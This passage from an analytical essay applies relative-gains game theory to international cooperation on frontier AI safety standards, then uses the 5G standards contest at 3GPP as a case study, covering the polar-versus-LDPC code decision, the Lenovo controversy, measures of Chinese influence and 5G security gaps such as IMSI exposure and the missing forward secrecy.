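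In the shared-benefit game, each side also wants the other to comply. The rival's compliance is worth 1.5 + 0.5*r*, where the second term is the satisfaction of seeing the rival lose more than it gains by complying. A government that backs a strict safety standard may therefore look as if it wants to slow its competitor down, even when its concern about safety is sincere. This suspicion should be weaker when complying is only a small burden. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

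Snidal (1991) similarly found, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, that wanting to do better than a rival matters much less when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less again when there are more than two competitors. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the hardest part of the realist case, and Snidal offered a further proof that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows. Even if Snidal is right, his result may offer little reassurance about frontier AI, where two countries matter far more than the others.

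### Where four frontier safeguards fit

Rivalry most clearly helps with securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so the owner gets most of the benefit from protecting them. If the likely thief is the rival, the safeguard also puts the rival at a disadvantage, so the case for adopting it grows with *r*. Agreeing on a shared standard is harder, because a government may want strong security at home and weak security abroad. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still jointly develop high-level protocols that don't reveal weaknesses in existing systems. Countries have already done something similar for cryptography through ISO, while keeping their own implementations secure.

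This placement is disputable, though. If terrorists stole a dangerous model from a Chinese laboratory, Americans would be at risk too, so each side has some interest in the other's security. And a developer that publishes its weights doesn't benefit from securing them.

Biological misuse tests are closer to the shared-benefit game, at least if a bad result leads the developer to restrict or delay the model. The developer then loses time and revenue, while people everywhere are safer from an engineered pathogen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the general problem that companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on third parties or is hard to trace. But a pandemic would also hit the developer's own country, and if its government expected protection at home alone to outweigh these losses, the tests would be a home-benefit safeguard. Nobody has good enough estimates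 to say which description is right, and the answer could differ between a government and the company it regulates.

Developing the tests jointly is also difficult because methods for drawing out everything a model can do may show a rival how to improve its models, and a precise measure of a dangerous ability could guide someone who wants to build it. Some of the necessary expertise is secret. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on written protocols or verification methods. Their conclusion concerns research cooperation and does not rule out a standard that only specifies when developers must test and what they must record.

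In incident reporting, agreeing on what counts as an incident is mainly a compatibility problem, since common definitions would let countries combine their records. Filing a report is more like providing a shared benefit, because the reporting company risks embarrassment or a lawsuit while its competitors learn from its mistake without taking that risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that some safety advances bring little competitive advantage and comparing them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The comparison fits a faulty component better than a successful attack on a model, because a report of the attack may show others how to repeat it. Reporting only to a domestic regulator would avoid much of this risk and keep more of the benefit within the country.

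The hardest standards to classify are limits on loss of control, which are meant to stop a developer from building or running a system that people could no longer correct or shut down. If such a system could harm everyone, restraint looks like a shared-benefit safeguard, with a strong temptation to let the other side slow down. But the side that builds the system would also be harmed. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. Restraint can then last without punishment, provided each side believes the other will keep to it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma.

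Much depends on how likely the disaster is. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop unsafely expect 68 points each if no disaster occurs, against 59 each for two who always develop safely. Once the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13%, both do worse by developing unsafely than they would if both developed safely. Governments that disagree about whether the real risk is above or below such a level will also disagree about whether developing safely would leave them both better off. A country's position in the race also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the gap between two states in its model because the leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners.

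The formula with *r* is least convincing here. A side with *r* = 1 would be indifferent to a catastrophe that hurt both countries equally, but it is hard to believe that any government would be indifferent to its own destruction, even if its rival were destroyed too.

### What the games leave out

Real governments and companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating. Suppose two sides play the shared-benefit game every year, and each stops complying for good once the other cheats. With *r* = 0, they can sustain compliance if next year's payoff matters to them at least a third as much as this year's. With *r* = 0.5, it must matter at least about 71% as much. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but rivals must give more weight to future payoffs than neutral parties do, and they may give them less if they expect one side to win the race soon.

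Punishment also requires each side to know what the other is doing. In the games, everyone can see who has complied, but outsiders often can't see a company's internal safeguards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. In that model, the firms find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors as go-betweens, since competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access to their systems. A standard could help by specifying the evidence an auditor needs, though both countries would still have to trust the auditor.

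Domestic regulation can change the payoffs directly. In the shared-benefit game, a fine above 0.5 + 1.5*r*, or 1.25 when *r* is 0.5, would make complying the better choice. A standard would give the regulator a specific requirement to enforce. But the government that sets the fine may also worry about falling behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and requiring safety measures that slow it, especially if they think others are not taking comparable measures. Voters who fear an accident at home push governments toward requiring those measures, but the games leave out this pressure.

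The games also treat a firm and its state as a single player, but a company can profit from safeguards that do nothing for its country's strategic position. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which a provider can charge more for a safer model because its business customers bear some of the cost when things go wrong. In that market, competition among the customers generally increases investment in safety. The incentive is probably weaker for harms to people who are not customers, such as the victims of a biological attack. Companies also compete with others from their own country. An American developer may skip a shared-benefit safeguard because it is worried about another American developer, in which case better relations with China would not change its decision.

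## The 5G contest at 3GPP and how much influence China gained

The games above treat a firm and its government as one player. The 5G dispute can test how well this assumption fits China, because 3GPP's members are mostly companies and they put their positions in writing. Their papers from 2016 show Chinese firms on different sides of the best-known decision. Later counts of posts, papers and patents indicate that Huawei played a large part in 5G, but that neither Huawei nor China could settle the standard alone.

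### How 3GPP decides

A company joins 3GPP through one of seven regional standards organisations, such as ETSI in Europe, ATIS in North America or CCSA in China. It can join through several at once by using subsidiaries, and Huawei has taken part through both ETSI and CCSA. ITIF, a Washington think tank, reported in *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021) that 3GPP had 710 members, of which 128 had joined through CCSA and 57 through ATIS. The gap between Chinese and American membership is smaller than the difference between those two numbers, because 40 American members had joined through ETSI, compared with 10 Chinese ones.

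Most of the work happens in working groups, each responsible for one part of the system. Companies send them written contributions, and 3GPP's list for the radio group RAN1's five-day meeting in Lisbon in October 2016 has more than 2,000 entries. Many are "way forward" papers, short proposals listing the companies that support them. A company that lacks support can look for co-signers and resubmit its paper. In Lisbon, LG, Ericsson and Intel submitted a paper on how phones should report channel conditions, and a later version also listed Samsung.

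The group's chair judges whether there is consensus. If there isn't, members can vote, and a proposal needs more than 71% of the votes to pass, according to Lenovo vice-president Huang Ying, whose account appears in China Policy's *global 5G standards*. Votes are a last resort, and ITIF found five technical votes in about two years, one of them cancelled. A member that misses three meetings in a row loses its vote and regains it only at the second meeting it attends afterwards. Keeping one engineer in the process costs around $300,000 a year, so the attendance rule favours large firms.

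If every member had voted in 2021, the members of CCSA and the ten Chinese companies in ETSI would have had about 19% of the votes. Blocking a proposal takes 29%, so they would have needed foreign support even for that. But not every member attends every meeting, so their share at a given meeting could have been higher.

### Choosing the codes for 5G

Radio signals pick up errors on their way to a phone. An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct those errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every channel has a maximum rate at which a good enough code can deliver data reliably. For 5G, engineers wanted a code that came close to this limit and had a small, fast decoder that used little power.

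Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes add check bits so that certain small groups of bits always contain an even number of ones. The receiver looks for groups that break this rule and adjusts its guesses about the bits until every group follows it. Each bit belongs to only a few groups, so a chip can do much of this work in parallel. This makes LDPC codes well suited to large blocks of data at high speed. They were already common in commercial hardware by 2016.

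Polar codes turn repeated uses of one channel into virtual channels of unequal quality. Suppose a channel loses half of all bits. Polar codes combine two uses of it to produce one virtual channel that loses 75% of its bits and another that loses 25%. Repeating the step gives four virtual channels with losses of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many rounds, almost every virtual channel is either nearly useless or nearly perfect, and the sender puts the message on the good ones. Kane (2018) describes polar codes as the first codes with efficient encoding and decoding that provably reach Shannon's limit for a wide range of channels. According to Clarke's *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes*, the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan published the idea in 2008, and Huawei saw its potential in 2010.

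RAN1 discussed which channel code to use for mobile broadband at three meetings in 2016, and Chinese organisations were split among the three candidates. In Gothenburg in August, Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel proposed LDPC for broadband data, and the Chinese firms ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo supported them. Huawei wanted polar codes, and was backed by the Chinese state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, but also by Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia. Ericsson, LG, Orange and the Chinese state-owned research institute CATT preferred to keep turbo codes, the kind used in 4G, at least for lower speeds.

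Two days before the Lisbon meeting, Huawei (2016) announced that polar codes had reached 27 gigabits per second in a field trial and could serve all the main uses of 5G. Its competitors were unconvinced. *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), a paper by the British decoder firm AccelerComm and co-signed by Ericsson, Orange, LG and Sony, warned of "significant risk" in using polar codes, for which no commercial decoder yet existed.

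By then, support was growing for a compromise that used LDPC for large blocks of data and polar codes for small ones. ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo signed it, as did Taiwan's MediaTek and the American company InterDigital, which had both backed LDPC in August. More than 20 companies had also signed a Huawei paper in favour of polar codes. Yet when the group asked which companies wanted a single code for all broadband data, only Huawei chose polar, as TechNode (2018) also reports. Lenovo chose LDPC. At about three in the morning, the group agreed on LDPC for large blocks and put off the decision on small ones.

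In Reno in November, 3GPP chose LDPC for the small blocks of broadband data as well, and polar codes for the control channel. This channel carries short instructions, such as when and on which frequencies a phone should listen, so it needs a code that performs well on small blocks. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who attended, called the result "an agreement of sorts". Most of the traffic uses LDPC, which Qualcomm's side backed, and a much smaller part uses the polar codes backed by Huawei's side. But a phone must read the control channel to receive the data, so every manufacturer needs both codes.

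### The attack on Lenovo

The decision attracted little public attention until 9 May 2018, when posts on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu accused Lenovo of failing to support Huawei. The timing mattered because Washington had just barred the Chinese equipment maker ZTE from buying American parts for seven years, and ZTE had suspended its main operations. According to Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018), some of the posts accused Lenovo of betraying China.

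Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, replied a week later in an open letter, which the company's chairman also signed. Liu wrote that Lenovo had supported LDPC in October 2016, then supported polar codes in November to protect its own interests and to safeguard the development of the country and its industry. He added that Lenovo had until then developed very little polar technology of its own. Liu had also spoken to Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who had no complaint about Lenovo's conduct, and the two agreed that Chinese companies should be united.

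People in Washington later cited this story as evidence that China directs its companies' votes. Defense One's *China Wants to Write the Tech Rules for 5G* describes a Lenovo representative voting for Qualcomm's proposal, facing a patriotic backlash and then changing sides. But Lenovo backed polar codes in November 2016, 18 months before the backlash, so the backlash cannot have caused the change.

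Lenovo's two positions answered different questions. By November the group had already chosen LDPC for large data blocks, and the main alternative to polar codes on the control channel was an older code from 4G. A company could consistently prefer LDPC for data and polar codes for control, which is the combination the group adopted.

### State direction, patents and customers

Liu's letter is still the best evidence for state direction, or at least for national loyalty. It describes a company backing a technology in which it had little stake, partly for the sake of Chinese industry. ITIF sees the episode as a sign of possible vote coordination and reads the letter as putting China's interests above Lenovo's, although Liu listed the company's interests first. Liu was also writing to people who had just called Lenovo a traitor, so he had a strong reason to make a commercial decision sound patriotic.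 Huang, the Lenovo vice-president, said at the time that such debates were about company interests, not national ones.

Moeller, Vencill and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Western Leadership in Global 5G Standards and Patents*, argue more broadly that the Chinese state directs companies' work on standards. They wrote the paper for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They argue that Huawei benefits from direct subsidies and cheap loans from state banks, and that Chinese authorities reward individual employees who get proposals accepted. They also accuse Chinese companies of threatening the businesses of people who sit on nominating boards, but their list of such tactics includes no specific meeting or victim. The subsidies would help explain why Huawei can send so many engineers to 3GPP, but they don't show that anyone in government told those engineers,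 or Lenovo's, which code to support.

China Daily's *Normal for firms to vote for technical standards* (2018) carried a simpler explanation, in a comment from the *Beijing News* arguing that Lenovo had first voted in line with the technology and patents it already held. This fits the Lisbon vote well and the Reno vote less well, although by Reno Lenovo probably had little to lose by supporting Huawei, because LDPC's place was largely secure. Huang also mentioned that Huawei and Lenovo had discussed their differences between the two meetings. This was coordination of a sort, but companies everywhere lobby one another before a vote.

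Neither explanation accounts for the foreign operators. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone had no national reason to help Huawei and were not competing with Qualcomm for patent income. But they bought Huawei's equipment, and ITIF considers such commercial ties more likely to have won support for Chinese proposals than the number of Huawei's patents. The same motive could have influenced China Mobile and China Unicom, so it is hard to tell whether these state-owned operators were following orders or helping their supplier.

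The 2016 papers look more like the work of firms with overlapping commercial interests than of a bloc. If the Chinese state had been directing its companies, it would probably not have left ZTE and a state-owned institute in rival camps in August. Alliances also changed with the topic. Huawei and Qualcomm fought over coding at the Lisbon meeting, but there they also joined Ericsson in signing a proposal on channel measurements. The attack on Lenovo may have changed how Chinese firms behaved afterwards. Any Chinese company that now considers supporting an American proposal over Huawei's knows about that attack, so the divisions of 2016 are a weaker guide to how Chinese firms behave today.

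### Counting posts, papers and patents

One decision cannot show how much influence China had over 5G as a whole, so researchers have looked for quantitative measures. Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* compares who attends meetings with who chairs them at 3GPP, the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols. The Chinese share of attendees had risen in these bodies, but people from Western countries remained a clear majority, and the Chinese share of chairs was well below the Chinese share of attendees.

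Huawei's own position was stronger. It had become the first company to send the most attendees to all three bodies, and it held more chairs than its attendance would predict. That is normal for a large company, and Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm also hold many posts at 3GPP. Baron and Kanevskaia expect Huawei's share of chairs to grow, because experience in standards bodies is the best predictor of who becomes a chair and Huawei has hired more experienced people than anyone else.

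A chair can decide that a group has reached consensus, or delay a discussion, and companies have sometimes accused chairs of favouring their employers. Counting chairs measures the opportunity for such favouritism, not how often it happens. Which region leads also depends on whether vice-chairs are counted. In 3GPP's groups on services and system architecture, ITIF found that companies with Chinese parents had held 11 chairs and 26 vice-chairs since 2011, while companies with North American parents had held 5 chairs and 50 vice-chairs.

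Written contributions are closer to the text of the standard. Using 2019 data from the patent analytics firm IPlytics, ITIF reported 19,473 contributions to 5G from Huawei and 15,072 from Ericsson. 3GPP approved 30% of Huawei's, 34% of Ericsson's, and 33% each of Qualcomm's and Nokia's. Despite its slightly lower approval rate, Huawei had more contributions approved than Ericsson, about 5,800 to 5,100. Moeller and colleagues found the same pattern, described Huawei's strategy as one of volume, and concluded that 3GPP was fairly resistant to influence by any one company or country.

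An approval rate is hard to interpret, though. A company can raise its rate by proposing only minor corrections, and one approved paper on channel coding may matter more than a thousand of these. ITIF therefore compared contributions with market share. In 2021 Huawei had 31% of the telecoms equipment market but only 22.9% on IPlytics's measure of approved contributions, so ITIF saw no sign of influence beyond what Huawei's market share would predict. But if subsidies built that market share, the Chinese state gained influence partly through the market, and comparing contributions with market share hides this effect.

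Patent counts are the least reliable measure. Companies themselves declare which of their patents are essential to a standard, and analysts disagree about which declarations to believe. Depending on the method, the leader is Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm, Ericsson or Nokia. Royalty rates rank the companies differently. Qualcomm could charge up to $16.25 per handset and Ericsson $5 under rates reported in 2017, while Huawei announced $2.50 in 2021. These rates partly reflect each company's licensing strategy, but they hardly suggest that Huawei dominates. Moeller and colleagues repeat an analyst's comparison of 5G to an airliner, in which Qualcomm, Ericsson and Nokia own the engines and wings and Huawei the seats and drinks trolleys. Polar codes are an exception to this comparison, since no 5G phone works without them.

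In the Utrecht University thesis *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G*, Xu (2025) tried to measure the importance of contributions as well as their number. The thesis covers change requests, which amend existing specifications, for a later version of 5G called Release 18. Xu defined four levels of technical impact, used the language model GPT-4o to help label a sample, and trained a smaller model on these labels to classify the rest. Xu found that Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson were the leading companies and China was the leading country. The United States had more influence through posts such as chair than its technical contributions would suggest.

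Xu's company ranking is more informative than the national one. One or two firms produce most of the contributions from Finland and Sweden, while China's total combines those of many companies, some of which compete with each other. That total shows the influence China would have if these companies acted together, but whether they do is disputed. The impact scores are also based on a judgement about the text of each request, so they may miss its commercial value.

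None of these studies shows how 5G would have differed without Chinese companies, but the answer is fairly clear for channel coding. Without Huawei's campaign, the control channel would probably have used an improved version of the 4G code. Huawei did influence a global standard, but it needed the support of foreign operators and chip firms, and it had to give up the more valuable data channel.

### One standard for 5G, and probably for 6G

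In the 2G and 3G eras, American networks used Qualcomm's CDMA while Europe required GSM, and China later promoted its own 3G standard. The 5G contest was more political but still produced one global standard. Companies wanted to sell the same equipment everywhere, and dividing the codes gave both sides a share of the gains, as in the more even version of the compatibility game.

Sanctions strained this in 2019, when the United States placed Huawei on a trade blacklist that restricts transfers of American technology. Both IEEE and 3GPP issued statements on how they would deal with blacklisted companies, then withdrew or reversed them after members objected. Washington also kept Huawei's equipment out of American networks and urged its allies to do the same. As a result, the market for 5G equipment divided along political lines, though 5G remained a single standard. Moeller and colleagues had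 imagined a worse outcome, in which North America and Europe left 3GPP to China and set up their own body.

So far 6G is following the same path. 3GPP's study of channel coding for 6G starts from LDPC and polar codes, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2025), and the moderators of that discussion came from ZTE and Apple. In June 2026, 3GPP approved the timetable for Release 21, which will contain the first 6G specifications. In *Building the 6G standard* (2026), Qualcomm expects the requirements to stabilise into 2029. Juan Montojo, who runs Qualcomm's standards work, is confident that everyone at 3GPP believes in "a single, global standard", according to IEEE ComSoc's *ITU-R WP5D IMT 2030 Submission & Evaluation Guidelines vs 6G specs*, though Qualcomm has a commercial interest in that outcome because it earns royalties wherever phones use its patents.

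Governments are less committed to working with everyone. In July 2026 the United States launched a multinational initiative to coordinate 6G development. Chen (2026), in *US rallies global partners on 6G as competition with China intensifies*, describes it as a new phase in the race to shape the technology. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* (2026) calls the initiative a political and policy forum and expects 3GPP to keep drafting the standard and ITU to keep approving it. In October Paul Dabbar, a US Commerce Department official, urged allies to coordinate on 6G equipment too. The commercial reason, according to Keith (2026) in *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment*, is that shared standards could help American and allied suppliers reach the scale they need to compete abroad.

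Some analysts fear a split in 6G standards. Groenewegen-Lau, in *Fragmenting technology*, warns that the United States and other governments want to avoid another global standard that helps Huawei and ZTE win a large share of the market. Tomás (2026), in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, reports a risk with more technical causes, including disagreements about network architecture. A single 6G standard is likely but not certain, because 3GPP's members have yet to settle many details.

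### How far the comparison with AI goes

The pressures that kept 5G a single standard are mostly missing from AI safety. A phone maker that ignored the 5G control channel would make phones that don't connect, but a developer that ignores a standard for biological misuse tests still has a working model. Developers in two countries with different capability thresholds could keep selling AI models indefinitely, at least where customers and regulators don't object.

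Patents made the 5G contest more bitter, but they were also part of the reason companies sent hundreds of engineers to 3GPP, because an accepted proposal could bring in royalties for years. Few people expect to collect royalties on a capability threshold or a rule about when to pause training. That removes one cause of conflict, but also a strong commercial reason for companies to send good engineers.

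The compromise of 2016 would also be hard to copy. Engineers could give each side part of the system because LDPC and polar codes suit different tasks and work together in the same phone. If a safety standard let developers choose between an American threshold and a Chinese one, most would presumably choose the looser. Negotiators could instead divide the work by subject, with one country leading on cyber risks and another on incident reports. That would share the credit, but each side would still have to accept the other's limits.

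Engineers at 3GPP could measure error rates and estimate a decoder's size and power consumption, but companies ran their own simulations and often reached conclusions that suited them. Companies could do this even more easily when setting standards for frontier models, because people disagree about how to test them.

Companies vote individually at 3GPP, so Lenovo could openly disagree with Huawei. In SC 42 China has a single vote, so any dispute between Chinese developers has to be settled or hidden before the ballot. China's vote there would therefore be weak evidence that Chinese companies agreed with it. The single vote also gives China less formal weight than its many companies have at 3GPP, and a company cannot add to it by setting up subsidiaries.

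The treatment of Lenovo may be the part of the 5G contest most relevant to AI. A vote on an obscure technical question became a test of patriotism 18 months later, after relations with the United States had worsened. Experts from a Chinese AI company who supported a strict American safety proposal would run a similar risk, and Americans who supported a Chinese one might face questions in Congress. Nobody has measured how often this fear keeps people quiet, and Lenovo is only one case. But the fear could do more harm to safety standards than to 5G, because a company that opposes its own country's safety proposal can seldom justify its position by its patents or sales.

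## What happened to security in the 5G standards

The 5G specifications are more secure than those for 4G, but there is little sign that suspicion of Huawei caused the improvement. Huawei helped shape part of 5G, and many Western politicians feared what it might do with that influence. If rivalry improves what a standard requires, this fear should have led delegates to read Huawei's proposals closely and governments to demand stronger protection throughout the network. But Western companies blocked a fix that Chinese companies wanted for one serious weakness.

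### What researchers found in 3GPP's records

Niels ten Oever of the University of Amsterdam has co-written three studies of the politics of 5G standards. The most relevant to security is ten Oever and Becker's *Infrastructural Insecurity* (2023). In February 2023 they downloaded 71,380 emails from the mailing list of SA3, 3GPP's security group, and 7,027 from its subgroup on police interception. They also collected 525 meeting reports going back to 1999. They separated emails about travel and scheduling from those about technical and legal matters, then traced how 3GPP had responded to the disclosure of three weaknesses.

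The table lists these weaknesses alongside the 5G features that John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson described in *5G Security Update* (2022) at an internet standards meeting.

| Weakness | What an attacker could do | Response in 5G | Still open in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old signalling links between operators, known as SS7 | Track phones and intercept text messages from a distance | New links with encryption and mutual authentication | Links to older networks |
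| Phones send their permanent identity unencrypted | Identify nearby phones with a fake base station | Encryption of the identity | Operators may leave the encryption off |
| No forward secrecy between the phone and its home network | Decrypt recorded calls and data with a key stolen later | None on public networks | The whole weakness |

SS7 dates from the 1970s. Citizen Lab's *Finding You* (2023) explains that operators still open their networks to one another so that customers can use their phones abroad. Anyone who gains access to the links between these networks can misuse them.

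3GPP responded slowly in all three cases, while state agencies were already exploiting the weaknesses. In the journal version of the study, *Infrastructural insecurity* (2025), ten Oever and Becker attribute such outcomes to intentional practices that leave users open to attacks from which particular actors benefit. Intention is hard to establish from this material, though, because emails and meeting reports record who objected to a proposal but often not why. Delay can also have innocent causes. Operators have to keep old phones working, and the specifications are so long that flaws are easy to miss. *CellSecInspector* (2025) describes an automated search that found seven new flaws, all still present in the latest versions of the specifications.

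Evidence that China deliberately put weaknesses into 5G "remains elusive", ten Oever writes in PITG's *The Geopolitics Behind Your Phone's Signal*, a summary of the researchers' work for a group of public-interest technologists. This should reassure people about the specifications more than about Huawei's products. Anyone can read the specifications, and a weakness in them would expose Chinese users too, so they would be an odd place for China to hide one. Western governments worried mainly about equipment, which a supplier can alter with a software update, and a study of emails about standards cannot show whether that equipment is secure.

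In *Geopolitics in the infrastructural ideology of 5G* (2023), Maxigas and ten Oever asked why the West was so anxious about 5G. They studied the protocols of the internet, GSM (the European 2G standard) and 5G, and observed meetings of the main standards bodies. An earlier draft, *Geopolitics in the infrastructural ideologies of 5G* (2022), also mentions interviews with equipment makers and operators. They argue that Western fears reflected the loss of a dominant position to China, which could be true even if the security risks were real. But they assume that ideas about a technology express a country's place in the world economy, so their study illustrates this explanation more than it tests it.

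### How a phone reveals its permanent identity

Every SIM card holds a permanent number, the IMSI. In the invented number 262 01 0123456789, the first three digits stand for Germany, the next two for the operator and the last ten for the subscriber. A phone usually identifies itself with a temporary number, but if the network doesn't recognise that number, it requests the permanent one. In 4G and earlier generations, the phone sent the permanent number unencrypted. The phone and its home network share a secret key, but the network cannot look up that key until it has identified the subscriber.

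An IMSI catcher takes advantage of this. It is a fake base station that attracts nearby phones with a strong signal, then requests and records their identities. The phones reply before verifying that the station is genuine. Someone who sets one up outside a courthouse on Monday and at a demonstration on Friday can tell which phones were at both. *5G-Shark* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment that collected 4G identities with unmodified open-source software and off-the-shelf hardware.

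5G addresses the problem by giving the phone a public key that belongs to its home operator. The phone uses this key and a fresh random value to encrypt the last ten digits, so the result looks different each time and only the home operator can read it. The country and operator codes stay readable because a foreign network needs them to route the request. If only one visitor in a small town uses a particular foreign operator, a listener can still follow that phone.

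The larger gap is that phones and networks must support the encryption, but operators don't have to use it. *5G Network Security Practices* (2024) explains that operators can choose a "null" setting, which makes the phone send its identity in the new format without encrypting it. The listener in the example would again see 0123456789, even though the network complied with the specification. Preuß Mattsson told the 2022 meeting that leaving the use of such encryption optional was no longer considered best practice, though he expected operators in much of the world to turn it on.

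Deployment has been slower. In *European 5G Security in the Wild* (2023), Lasierra and colleagues recorded signals in six Spanish cities using SIM cards from two operators. Most of the networks still relied on 4G equipment for control messages, so they lacked 5G's identity protection and inherited weaknesses from 4G. Of more than 176 commercial 5G networks worldwide at the end of 2021, only 22 could run without 4G. In 2026, Lasierra and colleagues still described the null setting as the default in current deployments, citing other researchers' work.

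A phone that falls back to 4G loses the protection too, and a fake base station can force it to do so. Temporary numbers, which should prevent tracking, can also make a phone trackable. In the 2026 tests, several commercial networks assigned successive numbers that rose in small, nearly regular steps. If a phone has number 5,000 in the morning and a phone with number 5,004 appears nearby after lunch, a listener can guess that they are the same phone without learning the IMSI.

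None of this depends on who made the equipment. An operator could replace every Huawei antenna with one from Ericsson and still leave the encryption off.

### The fix that Western companies blocked

The third weakness is the strongest evidence that rivalry did not improve security. The secret key on a SIM card stays the same for years, and the phone and network derive each session's temporary keys from it. A spy agency can record encrypted traffic now, steal the SIM key later and decrypt the recording. Preuß Mattsson called one such theft, from the SIM maker Gemalto, a disaster that may have exposed billions of keys. According to ten Oever and Becker, American and British secret services have exploited the weakness.

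Forward secrecy would prevent this. The phone picks a random number *x* and sends the network gˣ, and the network picks *y* and sends back gʸ. Both can compute gˣʸ, but in practice someone who has only heard the two messages cannot. The phone and network use the result to make the session key, then delete *x* and *y*. A thief who obtains the SIM key a year later cannot work out the session key. An agency with a stolen SIM key could listen in only by interfering with the connection while it was happening, which is harder and more likely to be discovered.

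At a meeting in Reno, the security group considered a proposal to add forward secrecy to 5G's standard login procedure. Companies from France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected without giving technical reasons, according to Preuß Mattsson. Swedish, Finnish, Chinese, German and other American companies were in favour. Preuß Mattsson was not a neutral observer, because his employer, Ericsson, was promoting forward secrecy elsewhere, but ten Oever and Becker give much the same account of who blocked the proposal. In 2022, three years after the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist, the login procedures for public 5G networks still had no forward secrecy.

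Ten Oever and Becker conclude that the objectors were protecting their governments' ability to spy. This is plausible because the weakness is useful only to an attacker with large resources, and the services known to have exploited it came from two of the three countries. But American companies were on both sides, and nobody has published an instruction from a government. Operators may also have objected because of the extra messages, the work of upgrading their systems or the need for new SIM cards. The extra computation looks like a weak reason, at least now, because *Active Attack Resilience in 5G* (2025) presents a version of the login procedure that adds forward secrecy with only a minor increase in computation.

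The companies did not divide into Chinese and Western camps. Nor did they in a smaller dispute in November 2025, when the chair asked the security group to agree that contracts between operators and subscribers currently provide the basis for authorising the data processing a network needs. Apple, Xiaomi, Vivo and OPPO all objected, according to 3GPP (2025). All four make phones, which probably mattered more here than where they are based.

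Ericsson took forward secrecy to the IETF, where *Forward Secrecy Extension to the Improved Extensible Authentication Protocol Method* (Arkko, Norrman and Preuß Mattsson, 2025) specified it for another of 5G's login procedures. That extension is also optional.

### Interception that governments asked for

3GPP also writes standards for police interception. Most countries require operators to be able to intercept a suspect's communications, and 3GPP's interception subgroup specifies how a network can do this. *Lawful Interception in mobile networks* (Rizzo, 2022) explains that the standards supply the technical means, while national law determines which parts an operator has to use. The demand for interception predates the dispute over Huawei. ETSI, which works with 3GPP on interception, refers to an EU Council resolution on the subject from January 1995.

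In *Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G amid US–China competition* (2024), Becker, ten Oever and Nanni used the same email-gathering method to study interception standards. They found none of the rivalry so visible elsewhere in 5G. European and American governments helped write the standards, but the Chinese government did not. The researchers' slides, *The standardisation of lawful interception technologies in the 3GPP* (2022), add that equipment makers and operators everywhere implement these standards, which would include Huawei. The governments take part openly. In October 2024, two German police forces, a German security agency and the Swiss regulator put their names to *TS 33.126 cleanup and supplementation* (2024), a request to correct the interception requirements.

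Interception under a court order differs from a flaw, and many people who want secure networks also want the police to have this power. But an access point built for the police is also a target for spies. According to PITG, attackers have reportedly used such access points against American networks. Two 3GPP drafts from January 2026 address this danger, though neither gives the attacks as its reason. One sets out security assurance for interception systems (3GPP, 2026). The other, *TR 33.801-06* (2026), is a 6G study that includes the ways an attacker might threaten interception systems.

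China can set its own requirements at home, so its absence from the subgroup is not a sign of restraint. Becker, ten Oever and Nanni think this absence adds to distrust of 5G and argue for involving China more in the work. Greater trust would be welcome, but adding another government with an interest in interception would not necessarily make users safer.

### Why 5G still became more secure

5G encrypts subscribers' permanent identities, calls for changing temporary ones more often, and makes it harder to redirect a connected phone to an older network. Newer versions also require support for checking whether a user's data was altered in transit, though using the check is optional. Most of these changes address attacks engineers already knew from 2G, 3G and 4G. Their timing also fits ordinary engineering better than rivalry. 3GPP completed its first 5G security specification in 2018, the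 year before the United States blacklisted Huawei, although Washington already distrusted the company. Rivalry may have made some delegates more careful, but nobody has identified a protection that 3GPP adopted because of Huawei.

Law had a clearer effect. Where governments required interception, companies spent decades building it into successive generations of standards. No comparable law required forward secrecy, and a few objections were enough to keep it out of the standards.

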